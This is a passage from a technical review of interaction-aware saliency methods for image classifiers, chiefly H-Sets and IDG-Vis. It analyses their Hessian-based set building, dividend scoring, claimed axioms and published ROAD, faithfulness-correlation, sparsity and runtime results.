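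A 224×224 colour photograph has 150,528 values, so five sets of 2,000 features cover at most 6.6% of them. Building a set requires only the seed's row of the Hessian if that row has enough entries above the threshold. A separate stage then uses gradients to score each set.

Mehrotra and colleagues' text and printed pseudocode differ on how SAM is used. In the text, SAM helps choose the seeds and also encourages each set to stay within one region. The pseudocode uses the masks only to choose seeds, so a set could spread across the whole image. It also leaves out the sorting by strength in step 4.

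### A formula borrowed from an attack

The Hessian of a ReLU network's logit is zero almost everywhere, so step 3 needs a smoothed network. The formula that Mehrotra and colleagues print for this purpose is

h(z) = 1 + z/√(z² + τ) for z < 0, and z/√(z² + τ) for z ≥ 0,

where τ is a small constant. As noted earlier, this approximates ReLU's slope: it tends to 0 for large negative z and to 1 for large positive z. If h replaced ReLU itself, as Mehrotra and colleagues write, no neuron could output more than 1 and the trained network would compute completely different logits.

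The formula comes from *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (2018), which describes an attack that changes a classifier's prediction while keeping its saliency map looking normal. Controlling a gradient map requires second derivatives, so the attack replaces ReLU's derivative with h during back-propagation and leaves ReLU itself unchanged. H-Sets probably does the same.

Even so, like a sharp SoftPlus, h gives each neuron noticeable curvature only near its kink. Mehrotra and colleagues use τ = 0.001 in their plots. With that value, the mixed derivative for the earlier example ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) at (1, 1) is about 0.001, far below the threshold of 0.5. H-Sets would link the two features only if x₁ + x₂ were within about 0.12 of 1. A deep network has so many neurons that some are always near their kinks, but the pixels that H-Sets links may depend on which neurons those are.

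### Does every part of an interaction interact?

H-Sets builds sets from pairs on the same premise as Archipelago: if a group of features interacts, so does every smaller group inside it. Mehrotra and colleagues cite *Detecting Statistical Interactions with Additive Groves of Trees* (Sorokina, Caruana and colleagues, 2008) for the point that this follows directly from the definition of an interaction.

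Three features a, b and c can have a three-way interaction only if all three pairs interact. Suppose a and b don't interact, so the function is the sum of a part without a and a part without b. Adding a third part that is always zero, and so doesn't depend on c, makes the function a sum of three parts that each leave out one of the three features. The features therefore have no three-way interaction. The same argument applies to the other two pairs.

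The premise doesn't hold for Harsanyi dividends. In the hummingbird game, the trio has a dividend of 1, but the pair of beak and flower has a dividend of 0. That pair still counts as interacting under the additivity definition, because its joint effect is 1 when the wing is visible. Finding all the interacting pairs therefore requires testing pairs in more than one context.

The premise also doesn't guarantee that the smaller interactions are strong enough to pass a threshold. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measured how often they are, using 20 examples each from a film-review task and an image-captioning task. They described the model's outputs on masked inputs with Fourier coefficients, another way of assigning one number to every set of features. For each of the strongest sets, they removed one feature at a time and checked whether the smaller set was also among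 the strongest. On average, more than 80% of the smaller sets were.

This is encouraging, but the smaller sets within a pair are single features, so part of the 80% does not concern pairs inside larger groups. Fourier coefficients also make the premise easier to support, because a rule that needs three patches at once has equally large coefficients for all of its subsets but a non-zero dividend only for the full set of three. Finally, the test measured effects across many masked inputs, whereas H-Sets uses the Hessian at a single image.

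### Pairs without a larger interaction

A method can use the premise to rule out larger groups but not to confirm them, as Archipelago's merged pairs showed. For example, x₁·x₂ + x₂·x₃ + x₁·x₃ has no three-way interaction, but the mixed derivative of every pair is 1, so H-Sets would put all three features in one set. It would do the same for x₁·x₂·x₃ at the input (1, 1, 1).

Sorokina and colleagues use the premise more cautiously, only to choose which trios to test. If all three pairs in a trio interact, they train a second model that can't use the three features jointly, and report a three-way interaction only if the error rises by more than three standard deviations. *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* offers another test, based on the third mixed derivative, which is 0 for the sum of three products above and 1 for x₁·x₂·x₃.

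H-Sets has no such second step, and adding one would take a lot of computation. A set of 2,000 features contains about 1.3 billion trios, and confirming an interaction among all 2,000 would require far more than checking those trios. It is therefore safer to describe the method's sets as groups of linked pixels than as interactions of order 2,000.

Most pairs of features in a set may not interact. Filling a set of 2,000 features from one row checks only the 1,999 pairs that include the seed, out of about two million. When new members also act as seeds, two features can end up in the same set because a chain of other features connects them, even if they don't interact directly.

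An example from Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017), in *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*, illustrates this:

x₁·x₂ + sin(x₂ + x₃ + x₄).

The function has two groups of interacting features, the pair {1, 2} and the trio {2, 3, 4}. Suppose x₂ + x₃ + x₄ = 5 and the seed is x₁. The Hessian row for x₁ adds x₂ to the set. The mixed derivatives of x₂ with x₃ and x₄ are both −sin(5) ≈ 0.96, so x₃ and x₄ are added too. The final set has four features, although x₁ doesn't interact with x₃ or x₄.

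### Interactions that the threshold misses

If x₂ + x₃ + x₄ = 1 in the same example, the mixed derivatives among these three variables are −sin(1) = −0.84. The interaction is nearly as strong as before, but H-Sets keeps only entries above +0.5, so it stops at {1, 2}.

H-Sets keeps the sign of the pair scores, so it would not link the two features of the redundant model h, whose mixed derivative is −4. This is a serious gap, since redundancy seems common in image classifiers. Tsang and colleagues avoid the problem in Archipelago by squaring the scores.

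As with dividends, a negative entry doesn't always mean redundancy. For example, a neuron might detect an edge by adding the pixels on one side and subtracting those on the other. If this neuron raises the logit, then near its kink, two pixels on the same side have a positive mixed derivative, while two on opposite sides have a negative one. H-Sets would link pixels within each side but not across the edge, even though the neuron responds to the contrast between the two sides. Comparing the absolute value of each entry with μ would fix this with almost no extra computation.

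A threshold on the Hessian can also miss an interaction because the Hessian's values depend on the image at which it is computed. For x₁·x₂·x₃, the mixed derivative of each pair equals the third feature, so all three are zero at the origin. Many networks receive pixel values with the average subtracted, so the origin need not be a black image. At (0.4, 0.4, 0.4), these derivatives are 0.4, still below the threshold.

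Growing sets through chains sometimes helps here. At (1, 1, 0), x₁ and x₂ have a mixed derivative of 0, but each has a mixed derivative of 1 with x₃. Starting from x₁, H-Sets finds x₃ and then x₂, recovering all three features.

### Which design choices matter?

Mehrotra and colleagues varied one part of the method at a time and measured the effect with ROAD. This test removes the highest-ranked pixels in steps, fills the gaps by noisy interpolation and records how much the classifier's performance falls. A higher score indicates a more faithful map.

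With SAM, IG seeds scored higher than random seeds for all four networks on both datasets. The largest gap was on CUB with VGG16, where IG seeds scored 0.65 and random seeds scored 0.50. The table averages the published scores over the four networks.

| Seeds | Segmentation | ImageNet | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Random | SAM | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| IG | None | 0.32 | 0.59 |
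| IG | Quickshift (an older method) | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| IG | SAM | 0.34 | 0.63 |

SAM made no difference with random seeds and helped somewhat with IG seeds. On ImageNet, the benefit came almost entirely from ResNet101, which scored 0.26 with SAM and 0.18 without segmentation. On CUB, three networks improved and MobileNetV3 got slightly worse.

One explanation is that the highest IG scores tend to cluster, so without SAM several sets grow from nearly the same place. Discarding each mask after use spreads these seeds out, while random seeds are already spread out. The maps on CUB were also more concentrated without SAM, as we would expect if the sets overlapped.

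Changing the threshold μ from 0.1 to 0.8 hardly affected the results. For MobileNetV3 on ImageNet, ROAD stayed between 0.37 and 0.41 with no clear trend. Mehrotra and colleagues take this as a sign that the method reliably detects meaningful interactions. A simpler explanation is that the sets fill up at almost any threshold, so the limit ν determines what goes in.

Their sparsity scores, measured with the Gini index, support this explanation. The index is close to 1 when a map concentrates its weight on very few features. If a map gives equal weight to a fraction p of the features and zero to the rest, its Gini index is 1 − p. The table compares the published scores for MobileNetV3 on ImageNet with the index for five full sets that don't overlap, assuming equal weights and 224×224 images.

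| Limit ν | Published sparsity | Five full sets | ROAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| 2,000 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.37 |
| 3,000 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| 5,000 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.37 |

The close match suggests that the sets were nearly always full. If more than 2,000 entries exceed even the highest threshold, and the strongest are added first, every value of μ produces the same set. On CUB, sparsity stayed near 0.90 for thresholds up to 0.7 and rose to 0.97 at 0.8, perhaps because some sets no longer filled up. Even at 0.8, the ROAD score was 0.607, close to the default's 0.610.

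In the same table, the smallest sets, with 250 features, had the highest ROAD score, so larger sets didn't make the maps more faithful. Mehrotra and colleagues conclude that a few strongly interacting features are enough to explain a prediction, but they chose 2,000 features because the maps look more coherent. The result may also mean that most of the score comes from the seeds and the features closest to them.

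The number of sets also mattered little. Going from one set to five raised ROAD by at most 0.02 on ImageNet. On CUB, ResNet101 gained the most, from 0.58 to 0.63, while VGG16 fell from 0.66 to 0.65. Each extra set added about 2.5 seconds per image for VGG16 on CUB, on top of a fixed time of roughly 13 seconds.

### The missing comparison

None of the published ablations removes the Hessian. A direct test would keep the same seeds, masks and set sizes, but fill each set with the features that IG ranks highest in the seed's region. If those maps scored as well, the second derivatives would add nothing to faithfulness. This comparison is more important because IG seeds work well, which shows that first-order information accounts for part of the result.

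A second control would fill each set with the pixels nearest to the seed. Tsang and colleagues (2017) proved that features can interact in a network only if they feed into a common hidden unit. In a convolutional network, neighbouring pixels share many more units than distant ones do, particularly in the early layers. A seed's strongest Hessian entries may therefore lie close to it in almost any photograph, and a square patch around the seed might do nearly as well as a set grown from those entries.

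### Does segmentation force object-shaped answers?

SAM is good at outlining objects. If a classifier relies on something else, such as a watermark, a method that starts from SAM's masks might still highlight the object and hide the problem.

To address this worry, Mehrotra and colleagues tested H-Sets on DecoyMNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a planted patch that correlates with the correct label. They trained a classifier on these images, and the H-Sets map highlighted the patch even though the digit was clearly outlined. They attribute this to using curvature to find the sets. They also state that the scores come strictly from second derivatives, although their own formula for the scores uses first derivatives.

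The test shows that segmentation doesn't always hide a shortcut. But it consists of example maps, with no count of how often the method found the patch and no comparison with other methods. The patch is also an easy case, since it is a compact region that SAM could outline by itself. IG may have placed a seed there too, in which case the map could highlight the patch even without the Hessian.

A shortcut without a clear outline, such as a faint tint or a texture across the whole background, would be a harder test of the segmentation. To test whether a method detects interactions, researchers could plant two marks in separate regions and make the label depend on their combination. A successful method would put both marks in the same set.

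## Do directional-gradient set scores measure interaction?

H-Sets finds its pixel sets with second derivatives. A separate stage, IDG-Vis, gives each set a single number that determines how bright it appears in the heat map. Mehrotra and colleagues describe this number as an estimate of the set's Harsanyi dividend, but it measures how strongly the set influences the output, and it can be large even when the pixels' effects simply add up.

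IDG-Vis adapts Integrated Directional Gradients (IDG), a method for text classifiers. Sikdar, Bhattacharya and Heese (2021) used IDG in *Integrated Directional Gradients* to score the words and phrases of film and Yelp reviews. Heese (2021) also extended it to photographs in *Applying an Axiomatic Model Attribution Technique to Deep-Learning Image Modeling*, using segmentation to group pixels.

### How IDG scores a group

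IDG starts from a list of meaningful groups of features. In a sentence, the features are the numbers that encode each word fragment, and the groups are the fragments, words and phrases in the sentence's parse tree. For a group S, an input x and a baseline x′, the calculation has four steps:

1. Take the change xᵢ − x′ᵢ for every feature in S and 0 for every other feature. Dividing this vector by its length gives a direction u(S) of length 1.
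2. Follow the straight line from baseline to input, as in IG, and average the slope of the output in that direction:
 IDG(S) = ∫₀¹ ∇F(x′ + t(x − x′)) · u(S) dt.
3. Divide the absolute value of IDG(S) by the total of the absolute values for all meaningful groups. Sikdar and colleagues call the result the group's dividend.
4. Add up the dividends of S and of all the meaningful groups inside it. This gives the group's value, w(S). The full input always has a value of 1.

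Harsanyi's calculation starts with the classifier's output for each coalition and finds the dividends by subtraction, whereas IDG starts with numbers called dividends and adds them up to get a value w for each coalition. Those numbers are the Harsanyi dividends of w, but w isn't the classifier's output on masked inputs, so they don't measure interactions in the classifier.

The published examples also contain very little interaction, even by IDG's own definition. In the review "Frenetic but not really funny", the phrase "not really funny" has a value of 0.454, which is the sum of the values of "not" (0.165) and "really funny" (0.289). The phrase's own dividend is therefore close to zero, although "not" reverses the meaning of "funny". In a two-sentence film review, the sentences have values of 0.620 and 0.380, which add up to the total of 1, so the dividend of their combination is zero to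 three decimals. The normalization probably explains these results. Each word fragment is represented by 768 numbers, each with its own dividend, so the total of 1 is split among thousands of single-feature dividends and only a handful of phrase dividends.

Sikdar and colleagues show a change of sentiment in these examples by colouring each phrase according to the sign of IDG(S) before they take the absolute value. They present the examples as evidence that IDG captures negation. They decided against quantitative tests because removing words produces inputs unlike the training data.

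### Why the scores are never negative

Sikdar and colleagues want w to be superadditive and never negative, like the value of a coalition in a well-behaved cooperative game. Superadditive means that two groups with no members in common are worth at least as much together as the sum of their separate values. Their main argument is that a player who would do harm can always choose to do nothing. They also compare importance to information, which is never negative, and argue that games without these properties are hard to interpret.

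A visible pixel is always part of the input, though, even when it harms the prediction. For example, showing more of the ladybug photograph changed the label to "newt". *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) draws a related contrast with cost sharing, the branch of economics from which IG borrows some of its theory. In cost sharing, higher demand never lowers the total cost, so nobody's share is negative, but a neural network's output can fall as a feature increases, and its attributions can be negative.

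Non-negative scores are still reasonable if they are meant to show only the size of an influence. But the sign of a dividend helps distinguish features that must appear together from features that can replace each other, and superadditivity rules out such redundancy in advance. Two spotty regions that can each supply the same 2 points supply only 2 together, whereas superadditivity would require at least 4.

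IDG doesn't evaluate the model on masked inputs, which Sikdar and colleagues also count as an advantage. But it evaluates the model at points between the baseline and the input, such as a half-faded photograph or a blend of a sentence with a blank one, and these aren't normal training data either.

### The same information as Integrated Gradients

The direction u(S) stays the same along the path, so it can move outside the integral:

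IDG(S) = Σ IG(i) / L(S), summed over all i in S,

where L(S) is the length of the vector in step 1. Anyone who has the IG map, the input and the baseline can therefore work out the IDG score of every group. The models f = 4·x₁·x₂, g = 2·x₁ + 2·x₂ and h = 4·x₁ + 4·x₂ − 4·x₁·x₂ all have the IG scores (2, 2), so IDG can't distinguish them. If the two features and their pair are the meaningful groups, each feature has a "dividend" of 0.29 and the pair has 0.41 in all three models.

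Dividing by the length also causes trouble with irrelevant features. For the function F = x₁ at (1, 1), the score is 1 for the first feature, 0 for the second and 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 for the pair. After normalization, the first feature has a value of 0.59, and adding the irrelevant second feature raises this to 1. This violates one of the paper's own axioms, that an irrelevant feature should add nothing. The paper's proof relies on a group keeping the same IDG score when an irrelevant feature leaves it, but the score changes because the group's length does. Even if the score stayed the same, the larger group would add its own dividend to the total. A real Harsanyi dividend is always 0 for a pair that includes an irrelevant feature, by the dummy axiom that Ren and colleagues proved.

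### What IDG-Vis changes

For a pixel set I, IDG-Vis draws random subsets T and adds up their directional gradients:

a(I) = Σ ∫₀¹ |∇F(x′ + t(x − x′)) · u(T)| dt, summed over the sampled subsets.

There is no normalization, and the absolute value is now inside the integral, so a positive slope on one part of the path can't cancel a negative slope elsewhere. Mehrotra and colleagues typically use 50 to 100 subsets and a similar number of points along the path.

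The IDG-Vis paper gives the correct formula for the Harsanyi dividend, with its alternating signs, just before this one. IDG-Vis leaves out the signs, so it adds the contributions of smaller groups that a dividend would subtract.

The additive function x₁ + x₂ has a slope of 1 for each feature everywhere on the path from the baseline (0, 0) to (1, 1), so each single feature scores 1. The direction for the pair is (1/√2, 1/√2), so the pair scores 2/√2 = √2 ≈ 1.41. The scores of all the subsets add up to 1 + 1 + 1.41 = 3.41, although the function's output is only 2. The pair's dividend is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, because the features contribute separately to the output.

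Restoring the alternating signs wouldn't be enough, because the formula also adds up the wrong quantity. With those signs, the directional gradients give √2 − 1 − 1 ≈ −0.59, which comes entirely from dividing by the length. Without that division and the absolute values, each subset's score is the sum of its members' IG scores, so the signed sum for the pair is 0 for every function, including those with interactions.

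The table compares several functions at the same input and baseline.

| Function | Dividend of the pair | IDG-Vis, pair only | IDG-Vis, all subsets | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ | 0 | 1.41 | 3.41 | 2 |
| 2·x₁·x₂ | 2 | 1.41 | 3.41 | 2 |
| 2·x₁ + 2·x₂ − 2·x₁·x₂ | −2 | 1.41 | 3.41 | 2 |
| −x₁ − x₂ | 0 | 1.41 | 3.41 | −2 |
| x₁ + x₂ − 2·x₁·x₂ (exclusive or) | −2 | 0.71 | 1.71 | 0 |
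| x₁ − x₁² + x₂ − x₂² | 0 | 0.71 | 1.71 | 0 |

The exclusive or shows one benefit of moving the absolute value. IG and the original IDG give it zero everywhere, while IDG-Vis gives it nonzero scores because the output rises and then falls along the path. However, the additive function in the last row has the same scores.

Every classifier has an additive counterpart whose gradient matches the classifier's along the straight path from the baseline, in every direction that IDG uses. This counterpart is a sum of functions, one for each feature, so it has no interactions. The function for feature i depends only on xᵢ, and at each value xᵢ takes on the path, its slope equals the classifier's ∂F/∂xᵢ at that point. (Features already at their baseline value can be left out because they don't affect any of the directions.) For 2·x₁·x₂, the counterpart is x₁² + x₂². Any score calculated only from these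 gradients is therefore the same for a classifier and its counterpart, however the score handles signs, lengths or subsets.

Gradients can reveal interactions if they are also taken at points other than the input. The SmoothHess method of Torop and colleagues, for example, takes them at images scattered around the input.

### Testing the axioms

Mehrotra and colleagues list nine axioms for a(I) and offer proofs that it satisfies them all, but no score can. Linearity requires every score to change sign when every output of the network does. If scores also can't be negative, they must all be zero, but the sensitivity axiom requires a non-zero score when changing a set changes the output. IDG-Vis breaks linearity because it takes an absolute value, which gives x₁ + x₂ and −x₁ − x₂ the same scores. The paper's proof of linearity leaves out the absolute value. In 2021, Sikdar and colleagues had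 acknowledged giving up linearity because their normalization is incompatible with it.

Under the approximate completeness axiom, the scores of all the sets add up to no more than the change in output. This fails for x₁ + x₂, where the scores add up to 3.41 and the change is 2. It also fails for −x₁ − x₂, where the change is −2 and the scores can't be negative. The paper's proof relies on the argument that a few sets must account for less than the whole change. That would be plausible if the scores divided up the change, but they don't, because the sampled subsets overlap, their directions all have length 1, and the absolute values prevent cancellation.

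The text also calls a(I) an expected value, but the formula sums the samples without averaging them. For x₁ + x₂, if each subset of the two variables is equally likely, including the empty one with a score of 0, the average score is 3.41/4 ≈ 0.85. The sum is then about 43 over 50 samples and about 85 over 100. Using the same number of samples for every set makes the scores comparable with each other, but not with the logit.

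Averaging wouldn't make the upper bound hold. At the input (0.1, 0.1), the output of x₁ + x₂ changes by only 0.2, but the average is still 0.85 because the slopes and directions are the same as before.

Normality, which gives the empty set a value of zero, holds by convention. Two more axioms depend on how many subsets the sum includes. Monotonicity means that a set never scores less than any of its subsets, and superadditivity means that merging disjoint sets never lowers their total score. Both hold if a(I) includes every subset, because enlarging a set then only adds non-negative terms. Both fail with a fixed number of samples. For x₁ + x₂ with 100 samples, each feature scores about 50 alone, but the pair scores about 85, while superadditivity requires at least 100. For the function x₁, the first feature also scores about 50 alone, but adding the irrelevant second feature lowers the score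 to about 43, which violates monotonicity.

The symmetry axiom needs the extra condition that the two features equal each other in both the input and the baseline. Sikdar and colleagues include this condition, but the H-Sets version omits it. For example, exchanging the features in x₁·x₂ doesn't change the function, but at (1, 3) their directional gradients are 1.5 and 0.5.

The full sum satisfies sensitivity, and sampled estimates almost always do. The scores also satisfy implementation invariance, meaning that two networks with identical outputs receive identical scores, apart from random variation in the sampling.

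These results apply to the formulas in the paper's main text. The pseudocode in Mehrotra and colleagues' supplement omits the absolute value and sums the samples without dividing by their number. With that version, scores can be negative and linearity holds if the same subsets are used each time, but positive and negative values of a directional gradient can again cancel along the path. Interpreting scores from the released software therefore requires checking which version it uses. The argument about additive counterparts applies to both versions.

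### Sampling subsets of a large set

An H-Sets set on ImageNet usually has 2,000 features. If each subset is equally likely, the number of features in a random subset has the same distribution as the number of heads in 2,000 fair coin flips. About 95% of sampled subsets have between 956 and 1,044 features, and small subsets almost never appear.

A random half of the set has about half of the set's total IG score, and its direction vector has a length of about L(I)/√2. Its directional gradient is therefore about 0.71 times that of the full set, if the features' contributions mostly have the same sign. Summing over a hundred samples then gives about 71 times the full set's directional gradient. The sampling adds computation and some noise but hardly any information about how the set's members combine.

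The extra computation can be small, because every subset uses the same gradients along the path. Sikdar and colleagues compute these gradients once and reuse them for every group. The H-Sets pseudocode puts the gradient inside the loop over subsets, so a literal implementation would need up to 10,100 gradient calculations per set instead of 101.

### A ranking by influence

IDG-Vis can still rank sets that another method has found. H-Sets would not normally give it the pair in x₁ + x₂, because the mixed derivative there is zero. But even when the detection stage correctly finds interacting pairs, the scores needn't reflect the strength of the interactions. Consider

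F = 10·x₁ + 10·x₂ + x₁·x₂ + 5·x₃·x₄

with all four features at 1 and a zero baseline. Both interacting pairs pass the default threshold of 0.5. The pair {1, 2} has a dividend of 1 and {3, 4} has a dividend of 5. IDG-Vis, summed over all subsets, gives {1, 2} a score of 35.8 and {3, 4} a score of 8.5, because the main effects of the first two features dominate.

This ranking makes sense if the aim is to find the pixels that matter most to the output. Archipelago's set score, which adds main effects to interactions, has a similar aim. However, Archipelago measures the change in output when a set appears, while IDG-Vis measures the change in output per unit of change in the pixels. For x₁ + x₂ at (1, 0.01), the features contribute 1 and 0.01 to the output but have the same directional gradient. A faint region can therefore rank as high as a bright one that contributes far more.

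The score also has a limited role in the finished map. H-Sets gives each of its five sets one score and combines the sets into a single image, so the scores determine the order and relative brightness of five blocks of pixels. Most of the map's detail comes from how the sets were built. Mehrotra and colleagues' ablations don't vary the scoring formula. Replacing IDG-Vis with each set's total IG score, or with Archipelago's score, would show whether IDG-Vis contributes to faithfulness.

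### What a real dividend would require

To estimate a dividend from gradients, the path has to change along with the set. Starting at the baseline and moving only the features in T, while all others stay masked, gives

v(T) − v(∅) = L(T) · ∫₀¹ ∇F(x′ + t·L(T)·u(T)) · u(T) dt.

For f = 4·x₁·x₂, v(T) is 0 for each feature alone and 4 for the pair, so the sum with alternating signs gives the correct dividend of 4. But there is no reason to use gradients, since one call to the classifier on the masked image gives v(T) directly.

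The harder problem is the number of subsets. A dividend for k features combines 2^k outputs, and random sampling estimates it poorly because the large positive and negative terms nearly cancel. Suppose a set of ten patches has a dividend of 1 and the outputs for its subsets typically have a magnitude of about 5. The average of the signed outputs is 1/1,024, or about 0.001. With 100 samples, the standard error of that average is 0.5, about 500 times the average itself. Reducing the error to 0.001 would take about 26 million samples, while the exact calculation takes 1,024 model calls.

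For 2,000 features, the signed average has to be multiplied by 2^2000, or about 10^602, so no realistic number of samples would give a reliable estimate. IDG-Vis produces stable numbers from 50 to 100 samples because it leaves out the signs, but without them it doesn't do the subtraction that isolates an interaction.

Smaller questions about these sets take few model calls to answer. Treating each of the five H-Sets sets as one feature requires only 32 masked images and gives the exact dividend for every combination of them. To look for interaction inside a set, one could split it into halves A and B and calculate v(A ∪ B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(∅), which takes four calls. The result equals the sum of the dividends of all groups with members in both halves. A non-zero result confirms that the halves interact, relative to the chosen baseline, but a zero could come from cancellation.

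Even an exact signed score can leave the type of interaction unclear. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Roccotelli and colleagues, 2026) uses an exclusive or of three features to prove that signed scores for pairs mix up what a feature contributes uniquely, what it duplicates and what it contributes only in combination. The paper proposes reporting all three for each feature, estimated from masked inputs without retraining the model.

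## Are interaction-aware maps more faithful, and what do they cost?

The most direct evidence comes from Mehrotra and colleagues' 2026 H-Sets paper, which compared H-Sets with five other methods on 1,000 correctly classified images. H-Sets had the highest ROAD score of the six on every network. But on one of the two datasets it barely beat IG, and on the other a fast method from outside the main comparison had a higher average. An H-Sets map took 16 to 46 seconds, while an IG map took a fraction of a second.

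### How ROAD scores a map

If a map ranks the pixels well, removing the top-ranked ones should quickly damage the prediction. But the removed pixels have to be replaced with something, and if they all turn the same colour, the outline of the removed area can reveal the class. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, trained a network only on masks showing which pixels a version of IG had selected in CIFAR-10 photographs. The network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for one that saw the full images. This leak distorts ROAR, an older test that trains a new classifier on the altered images.

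ROAD (Remove and Debias) fills each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

x = ⅙ · (sum of the 4 direct neighbours) + 1/12 · (sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours).

If some of the neighbours are also missing, the software solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network can't recognize the filled pixels as exact averages. ROAD doesn't retrain the classifier and takes less than 1% of the time ROAR does.

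Mehrotra and colleagues summarize the decline in one number:

The ROAD score is 1/(L + 1) · Σ [ F(x⁽⁰⁾) − F(x⁽ᵏ⁾) ], summed over k from 1 to L and averaged over the images.

Here x⁽⁰⁾ is the original image and x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k of the L removal steps. Their formula uses the classifier's output for the predicted class, but their text describes a fall in accuracy. If F is accuracy, which starts at 100% for these images, a score of 0.34 means accuracy averaged about 66% during removal.

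A good test should rank methods similarly whether it removes the most or the least important pixels first. Rong and colleagues (2022) compared the two rankings for eight attribution methods and found a rank correlation of 0.01 with a fixed fill colour and 0.58 with the interpolation, a large improvement but far from full agreement. Mehrotra and colleagues used only the most-important-first order, arguing that both orders give the same results, which overstates what Rong and colleagues found. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) also found that ROAD ranked eight methods inconsistently across networks and datasets.

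### Faithfulness correlation and the Gini index

Faithfulness correlation uses many random subsets of pixels instead of a ranking. The software replaces each subset with baseline values and records the change in the logit. It then calculates the correlation between each subset's average attribution and the change it caused. A value of 1 means that the map predicts the relative size of the changes perfectly, and 0 means that it has no linear relationship to them.

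To calculate the Gini index, the sparsity measure from the H-Sets ablations, sort the absolute scores from smallest to largest, call them φ₁ to φ_d, and let T be their total. Then

G = 1 − 2 · Σ (φₖ / T) · (d − k + 0.5) / d.

For four pixels, the scores (1, 1, 1, 1) give an index of 0 and (0, 0, 0, 1) give 0.75. The formula doesn't involve the classifier, so the index is the same whether or not the highlighted pixels affect the prediction.

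### The 2026 comparison

The four networks were VGG16, ResNet101, DenseNet121 and MobileNetV3, all convolutional. The table gives the ROAD scores, where higher is better.

| Dataset and network | IG | Archipelago | CAFO | CASO | MoXI | H-Sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, VGG16 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| ImageNet, ResNet101 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
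| ImageNet, DenseNet121 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet, MobileNetV3 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| CUB, VGG16 | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| CUB, ResNet101 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| CUB, DenseNet121 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| CUB, MobileNetV3 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.60 |

H-Sets beat IG by 0.03 to 0.31 on ImageNet but by only 0.02 to 0.05 on CUB's bird photographs. On CUB, IG beat Archipelago, CAFO and CASO on all four networks and MoXI on three. Accounting for interactions therefore doesn't reliably improve the score.

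CAFO and CASO have the same score in every row, so CASO's Hessian term made no measurable difference. This fits the earlier finding that the two methods produce nearly identical maps when a classifier is confident, as it often is on images it labels correctly.

MoXI came closest to H-Sets on three of the four ImageNet networks, and the comparison probably understates how well it can do. Mehrotra and colleagues used the version that starts from a masked image and adds patches. ROAD starts from the full image and removes pixels, so MoXI's removal search would have suited the test better.

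The tables also lack a random ranking, so we can't tell how much of each score is due to the map. On CUB, most scores are above 0.4, but telling similar birds apart depends on fine detail, so blurring almost any part of the bird may lower the output.

### DeepLIFT and LRP

The supplement adds two first-order methods, which use no second derivatives and don't score groups. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activation with its activation on the baseline image and passes the differences back through the network to the pixels. LRP (layer-wise relevance propagation) passes the output score back through the network, keeping its total the same at each layer. Sarpong and Commey count about one forward and one backward pass for each method, fewer than for IG.

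DeepLIFT beat H-Sets on ImageNet with VGG16 (0.431 against 0.34) and with DenseNet121 (0.425 against 0.38). LRP also beat H-Sets with VGG16, scoring 0.357. The next table averages the published ROAD scores over the four networks.

| Dataset | IG | LRP | DeepLIFT | H-Sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| CUB | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.63 |

DeepLIFT's small lead on ImageNet is uncertain because its scores varied more between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.07 for VGG16. Still, these figures are little evidence that a faithful ImageNet map requires interactions.

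DeepLIFT and IG are closely related, and Sarpong and Commey note that they give the same scores for some simple networks and small changes to the input. Yet on VGG16 they differ by 0.30, almost as much as the largest gap between H-Sets and IG. Choosing a different first-order method can therefore change the score as much as switching to an interaction method.

### Near-zero correlations and sparse maps

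Mehrotra and colleagues' table doesn't support their claim that H-Sets "consistently outperforms all other methods" on faithfulness correlation. H-Sets was clearly ahead in three of the eight rows: ImageNet with ResNet101 (0.251), CUB with VGG16 (0.124) and CUB with MobileNetV3 (0.128). It tied for first or led by 0.001 in three more. It lost on both datasets with DenseNet121, scoring 0.034 against 0.059 for Archipelago on ImageNet, and 0.029 against 0.144 for CAFO on CUB.

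Most of the correlations are close to zero, and their standard deviations range from about 0.1 to 0.4. On CUB with ResNet101, for example, H-Sets scored 0.123 with a standard deviation of 0.426. Only its result on ImageNet with ResNet101 is more than two standard deviations above zero. IG had a slightly negative correlation in all eight rows, including the four CUB rows where its ROAD scores were high, so the two faithfulness tests give conflicting results for IG.

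H-Sets scored 0.89 to 0.98 on sparsity, and IG scored 0.57 to 0.81. Sparse maps weren't always faithful, though. On CUB with VGG16, Archipelago's map was almost as sparse as that of H-Sets (0.92 against 0.93), but its ROAD score was 0.06, compared with 0.65 for H-Sets. On CUB with ResNet101, LRP had the sparsest map (0.983), but its ROAD score was 0.375, below IG's 0.61.

### Seconds per image

The supplement also gives the average running times, in seconds.

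| Dataset and network | IG | Archipelago | CAFO | CASO | MoXI | H-Sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, VGG16 | 0.13 | 9.44 | 0.04 | 2.44 | 20.51 | 23.58 |
| ImageNet, ResNet101 | 0.19 | 12.18 | 0.17 | 2.23 | 16.35 | 16.07 |
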